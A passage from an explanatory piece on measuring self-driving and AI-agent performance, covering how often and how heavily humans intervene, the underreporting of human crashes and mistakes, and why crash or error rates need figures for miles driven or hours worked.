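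A third measure is how often people step in and what they do. Telling a Waymo which lane to take is less help than steering a Tesla by remote control. Help can also go wrong. Engadget describes a remote operator who took over a Tesla, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a Tesla critic's reading of the latest federal crash reports, counts five interventions by remote operators and uses them to question whether the cars are really at Level 4. OpenAI's count of interventions in its research also needs to separate small kinds of help from large ones.

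Finally, comparing agents with people requires measuring people on the same work. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS, so a comparison that ignores this makes self-driving cars look worse than they are. Office workers presumably don't report all of their mistakes either, while an agent's harness can record everything it does. Calculating a crash or error rate also requires knowing how much driving or work was done. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company had said how far its cars had driven. Outsiders likewise can't calculate rates for AI developers that publish their successes or incidents without the number of hours or attempts.
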